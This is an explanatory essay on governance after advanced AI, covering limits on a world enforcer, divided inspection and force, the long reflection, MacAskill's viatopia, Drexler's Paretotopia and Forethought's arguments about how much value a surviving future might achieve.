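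The nation-state system is weakest when the state itself runs the dangerous programme. If a foreign government supports the laboratory, other countries can only protest, impose sanctions or go to war. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat.

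In Kukathas's Federation, communities may use force only in self-defence, but it is unclear whether creating a risk counts as aggression. Counting it as aggression would let any community attack a neighbour it fears, but otherwise nobody could use force against a community developing a dangerous virus until the virus was released.

Under polycentric governance, several bodies could slow the laboratory down. DNA suppliers could refuse its orders, insurers could refuse to cover it, and neighbours could quarantine visitors from the community. A court could make the community liable for any harm, but this would be a weak deterrent. If ten million people died and damages were set at $1 million per death, the community would owe $10 trillion. If it could raise only $10 billion, it would pay a thousandth of that. Once the laboratory can make its own DNA, other communities need a central body with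 the power to stop it.

UniGov could send inspectors and order the work to stop. Alexander's rule about pollution would probably cover a virus, but it could also be abused. In the same Slate Star Codex essay, he warns that if governments may ban whatever causes indirect harm, people will claim such harm from things they already dislike, such as gay marriage or religious schools. Communities that disapprove of the scientists' way of life could exaggerate the risk from their laboratory. To prevent this, the common rules could cover only mass death by a physical route, such as infection, and require independent experts to judge each case against a published standard.

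The enforcer could also impose conditions instead of a ban. It might allow the work on a remote island where staff spend two weeks in quarantine before leaving, or require scientists to use a weakened virus. If these precautions cut the neighbours' estimate of deaths a thousandfold, to 20 a year, the toll would be well below the number of lives the vaccines might save. If only a ban would work, then under Nozick's wider theory, people who forbid someone else's risky activity should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. If the ban cost the community $500 million a year, a billion neighbours would each pay 50 cents. This seems fair, but the payment is too small to deter a frightened majority from imposing bans.

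An effective answer therefore requires someone who can enter any laboratory, hear evidence and stop the work by force. This brings back the danger of concentrated power, but the power is limited to forbidding a short list of acts and doesn't extend to how people pray, trade or, in most cases, raise their children.

### How little power could an enforcer have?

A minimal enforcer would need to stop armed attacks, stop work that could cause mass death, inspect places where such work might happen, and free anyone a community held captive. It would also need to enforce basic protections for children. If some communities grew much faster than others, it might have to limit what any group could claim.

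The enforcer needs to be stronger than any likely attacker but weaker than the communities together. If there are 100 equally strong communities and each contributes 5% of its forces to a common army, the army is as strong as five communities were originally. Each community keeps 95% of its strength, so the army could defeat any alliance of up to five, but six together could defeat it.

This fails if one community is much stronger than the others, because the common army needs more power as the communities become more unequal. Suppose one giant has half the world's strength, and fifty equal communities share the rest. The army can match the giant only if every community, including the giant, contributes a third of its forces. The army would then be as strong as the fifty smaller communities combined, so they could no longer restrain it without the giant's help.

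AI could make this worse, because six communities with older models might together be no match for an enforcer with one superhuman system. The enforcer should therefore not have exclusive access to the strongest AI, and several communities should be able to examine the systems it uses. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who argues that freedom has depended on power being "answerable to more than one authority at a time". Chalmers would leave most decisions about using AI to professional bodies and similar institutions, but thinks states must coordinate to secure the most powerful models. He also concedes that local institutions, however many there are, can't undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few laboratories.

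It would help to divide the enforcer's jobs so that many bodies can inspect, but several must agree before force is used. If five independent inspectorates each have a 70% chance of finding a hidden laboratory, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. Requiring three of five councils to approve force would improve on the two-of-three rule for divided keys. With the same 20% error rates, wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals would both fall from about 10% to about 6%.

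These gains disappear if the inspectorates all miss the same things, for example because all five use the same AI. Having more inspectors also means more people might learn how to make a dangerous virus. It would be safer to have most of them check equipment, purchases and waste, and let only a few see the research itself.

American history suggests that a limited authority can fail by being too weak or by being captured. Under the first US constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states paid only part of what it asked for. The 1787 constitution created a stronger government with listed powers. Slave states then used that government against the right to leave, through the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which made federal officials help return people who had escaped to free states. This supports Kukathas's fear of capture, although the same government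 later abolished slavery.

The US federal government's listed powers grew. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to regulate trade between states covered wheat that an Ohio farmer grew to feed his own animals. It reasoned that farmers who do this buy less wheat, and that many of them together affect the national market. Almost any activity affects outsiders in that sense. Federal spending rose from about 2% of GDP before the First World War to more than a fifth now, though voters wanted much of the increase.

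Switzerland has been more successful at keeping its centre small. A new federal power needs a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The constitution caps the rate of the federal government's main income tax, and the authority to levy it expires at the end of 2035 unless voters renew it, as they have repeatedly done. A world enforcer could have similar limits on its budget and its list of forbidden acts. But foreign rivals and critics' ability to move abroad also help keep the Swiss government in check, and a world enforcer would face neither.

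A divided enforcer with few powers could plausibly prevent wars between communities of similar strength, protect people's freedom to leave their communities, and inspect a few thousand known laboratories and data centres. Whether it could stay limited depends partly on what it has to look for. It would have to watch everyone to stop someone from making a weapon as easy to build as Bostrom's imagined bomb, and dividing its powers among five councils wouldn't make the surveillance much less intrusive. Better vaccines, clean indoor air and screening of DNA orders would also help keep the enforcer small by leaving it fewer things to find and forbid in advance.

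## Should anyone choose the final arrangement, or only the next step?

Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander each describe a permanent arrangement. Choosing one now could be a mistake if people today are as wrong about important things as their ancestors were. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that many utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look quite dystopian. The usual alternative, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough during the AI transition, because many huge problems will arrive together. For example, someone will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time.

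He would rather aim for a good intermediate stage and leave the final arrangement to people who know more. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still tell that a good education will help.

### The long reflection

The first well-known proposal of this kind came from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes, proposes three phases for humanity. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes an early description in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out "what is ultimately of value" before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars.

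Safety has to come first because the reflection might take a very long time. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggestions ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years, and calls the idea spectacularly bad. To have a 90% chance of surviving a century of reflection, humanity would have to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below about one in 950, and the same chance of surviving 10,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in 95,000.

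This could take a lot of central control. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, which is the kind of momentous decision the reflection was supposed to settle. Even if people called such a government provisional, it would have to last as long as the reflection did and stop anyone from settling space early.

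In principle nearly everything else stays open. But *The long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and make moral progress. Mill would probably have agreed, since he thought people learn how to live partly by trying things.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version, and he lists Nozick's framework as another. He also no longer assumes that the intermediate stage must be long, because superintelligent AI could do a huge amount of thinking quickly. If AI advisers got through a thousand years of reflection in each calendar year, 10,000 years of reflection would take ten calendar years, and a yearly risk as high as one in 95 would still allow the same 90%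 chance of survival. But people would still need time to understand the results and argue about them, and AI can't speed that up nearly as much.

Forethought defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 60% chance of a best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, but a safe and pleasant society that was certain to stay at 45% of the best feasible value would not.

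MacAskill's provisional list of what to secure is less alarming than that example. It includes very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and ways of making decisions that let better arguments win. He also wants the structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This makes it harder to keep options open, because people who later decide that the structures are a mistake will struggle to remove them.

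How much central control a good future requires depends on how people pursue it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests slowing AI development when it starts to accelerate sharply, restricting claims to resources in space, and making new global institutions expire unless members renew them. If one group has to lead, MacAskill wants power divided within it, for example among several companies or the members of a democratic coalition.

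Intelsat, the satellite consortium, is his example of a temporary arrangement that worked. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and had them in force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But superintelligence, unlike communications satellites, might give the United States a way to dominate everyone who wanted to renegotiate.

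### Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more willing to describe what people should aim for. His "Paretotopia" (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) is a range of futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines AI expanding the world's resources a thousandfold. The rich could remain the richest and build starships, while even the poorest would have "orbital spacecraft".

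He argues that growth on this scale makes trying to take most of the wealth a bad bet. Suppose two countries each own half of everything, and each country values every doubling of its wealth equally. They can split the new total equally, or one can try to take 90% of it. The last row of the table assumes that a country whose attempt fails keeps only what it has now.

| | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000 times |
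|---|---|---|
| Equal split: gain for each | 0.6 doublings | 10 doublings |
| One takes 90%: its gain | 1.4 doublings | 10.8 doublings |
| One takes 90%: the other's result | loses 1.7 doublings | gains 7.6 doublings |
| Trying for 90% is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below | 59% | 8% |

With ordinary growth, a country might gamble on taking nearly everything, but with a thousandfold expansion it should accept a fair share unless it is almost certain to win.

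This depends on what the countries want. If one of them values every extra unit of resources equally, as Carlsmith's locusts would, it should try for 90% of the resources even with a 44% chance of failure. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and that decision-makers must see the whole expansion as a single choice. If resources grew a thousandfold in about 17 steps of 50% each, and leaders looked only one step ahead, they would face the temptation in the first column at every step.

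Abundance also doesn't stop a country from fearing its neighbours. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that rivals would need defences that work, and ways to verify, without revealing every secret, that nobody is preparing to attack. AI could help develop both.

Drexler's proposal needs the least central control of the three, since rivals could reach agreements without a world government. He wants many compatible policies rather than "one pattern on the world", so people could keep living in very different ways. But the division of resources might be harder to change later, especially if strong defences protected every owner. For now, he wants analysts to draft agreements that leaders can adopt once AI has discredited their old assumptions.

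### Why survival might not be enough

Drexler measures success against the present, whereas MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, measures it against the best that people could achieve. MacAskill therefore concludes that a safe and rich world might still waste most of its potential. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that its future, if it survives, would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, whereas making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

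The comparison depends heavily on both estimates. If the chance of survival were only 10%, roughly the highest that MIRI's leaders would give without drastic government action, the two gains would be equal. If surviving futures were already worth 90% of the best, preventing extinction would be more valuable. MacAskill also accepts that improving a good future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, and he concludes only that the two deserve similar priority.

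The low estimate for surviving futures comes from essays MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace, on an Earth restored to natural paradise. They argue that even this world could contain a terrible mistake that its inhabitants didn't notice, just as many people in slave societies didn't see that slavery was wrong. It might treat digital minds as property, or it might give them votes and create so many that they soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter most.

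They treat value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how one mistake could do so much damage. The table compares this product with a simple average for five factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores on the five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Four perfect, one 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

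If each score is random, with every value equally likely, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. Only about one future in 1,300 is worth more than half the maximum.

Those figures assume that the five scores are independent. If a society that gets one factor right tends to get the others right too, perhaps because it has good institutions, the outlook is much better. In the extreme case, where all five scores are always equal, about 13% of futures are worth more than half. The outlook also depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. If the scores are independent, the average future is worth 50% with one factor and 0.1% with ten.

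Multiplying the factors is itself questionable, because it makes a happy, free world with no diversity worth nothing, which few people would accept. If the worst possible score on a factor only halved the total, the average future would be worth 24%.

Forethought has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the five factors. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, even an ideal society confined to the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. If value has a ceiling, and good and bad things count separately, then misery around one star in 10^22 could spoil the rest. A wide range of futures would be nearly perfect only if people subtract the bad from the good before applying a fairly low ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that view implausible, because a tiny change in the balance could then turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

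They define value through gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be preferable to it. By this standard, people should give up many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, for a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this seems bizarre. Someone could reasonably reject the formulas if they are more confident that the common-sense utopia would be mostly good than that any formula is right.

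Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects instead that people discover what is worth caring about by living, so nobody can score every possible experience on a map in advance. This objection undermines the percentages, but a society that enslaved digital minds would still be making a serious mistake.

### Would people agree, or strike a good bargain?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it, so Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether they would come to agree on what makes a future good and then try to bring it about. Most people already value health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement doesn't show that people share the same final aims. Advanced technology would let people pursue those aims directly, and a life designed for constant bliss might look nothing like one designed to satisfy a person's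 wishes. People who want similar things now may therefore want very different things as technology advances.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, or ignore advice they dislike. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem remains whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to the same conclusion.

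Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to what most people want for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining through moral trade. A group that values only bliss and a group that values only wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each would get most of what it wanted. Groups with similar aims may have less to offer each other. If two groups want the universe to worship different gods, they can't easily both get what they want. Bargaining also needs widely shared power and protection against threats.

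The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who are not yet rich might give up distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they are comfortable, they may want the galaxies as well. This is a reason to agree on some divisions early, even though MacAskill generally wants to delay decisions about space.

Forethought estimates that a surviving civilisation would achieve 5–10% of the possible value. MacAskill's earlier estimate was below 1%. Further thought about the arguments changed the estimate a lot, which suggests that the arguments don't determine it very precisely.

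### Planning without a final victory

Toner distrusts plans that end in victory, but she thinks working backwards from a desired result is a fine way to think about strategy, as long as you don't become fixated on that one result. She hopes for a future of what Postrel calls "emergent, complex messiness". Her objection applies strongly to Plan C, which depends on a particular group winning, but much less to viatopia, which leaves the final arrangement open.

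MacAskill and Toner still partly disagree. MacAskill judges an intermediate stage by how close to the best future it is likely to bring us, while Toner would be satisfied with a world that kept experimenting forever, even if it never came near the best. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested combining the two ideas in a viatopia "all the way down" that never treats any answer as final. This is attractive, but a society can't keep every decision provisional, because some actions can't be undone, such as sending a fleet of probes to another galaxy.

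Refusing to plan doesn't keep the future open either. MacAskill replies that without a positive vision, people will get whatever markets and rivalry between countries produce. For example, the United States currently takes a permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space, and the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If governments don't agree on rules for space, the first country or company able to use that energy could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

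This is a good argument for planning ahead for irreversible decisions, but not for choosing a final form of society. Forethought suggests, for instance, that limits on claims in space could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could agree to that without sharing any idea of utopia, and Toner would have little reason to object.

### Is there a plan yet?

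Carlsmith gave his talk on goodness and competition at a July 2025 workshop where researchers and policy experts discussed what could follow human-level AI. David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he hoped the workshop would make more people realise that there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that it would instead give the impression that experts had the situation in hand. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a future that respects human interests.

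The talks did produce some useful disagreements. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Duvenaud wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

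Work in 2026 has proposed some fairly detailed final arrangements, including Ramsahoye's world federation and the four-actor constitution of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues. It has also proposed more concrete first steps, such as Amodei's waiting periods between generations of AI. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, is about how to govern AI while its effects remain uncertain. Winter and Bullock accept that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but look for policies that avoid much of the conflict.

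Duvenaud's complaint is therefore less true of the next year or two than it was, but it still applies to the period after that. A waiting period between models doesn't by itself lead to a world federation. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail who would control the strongest AI while countries negotiated a lasting settlement, or why whoever controlled it would agree to give it up.
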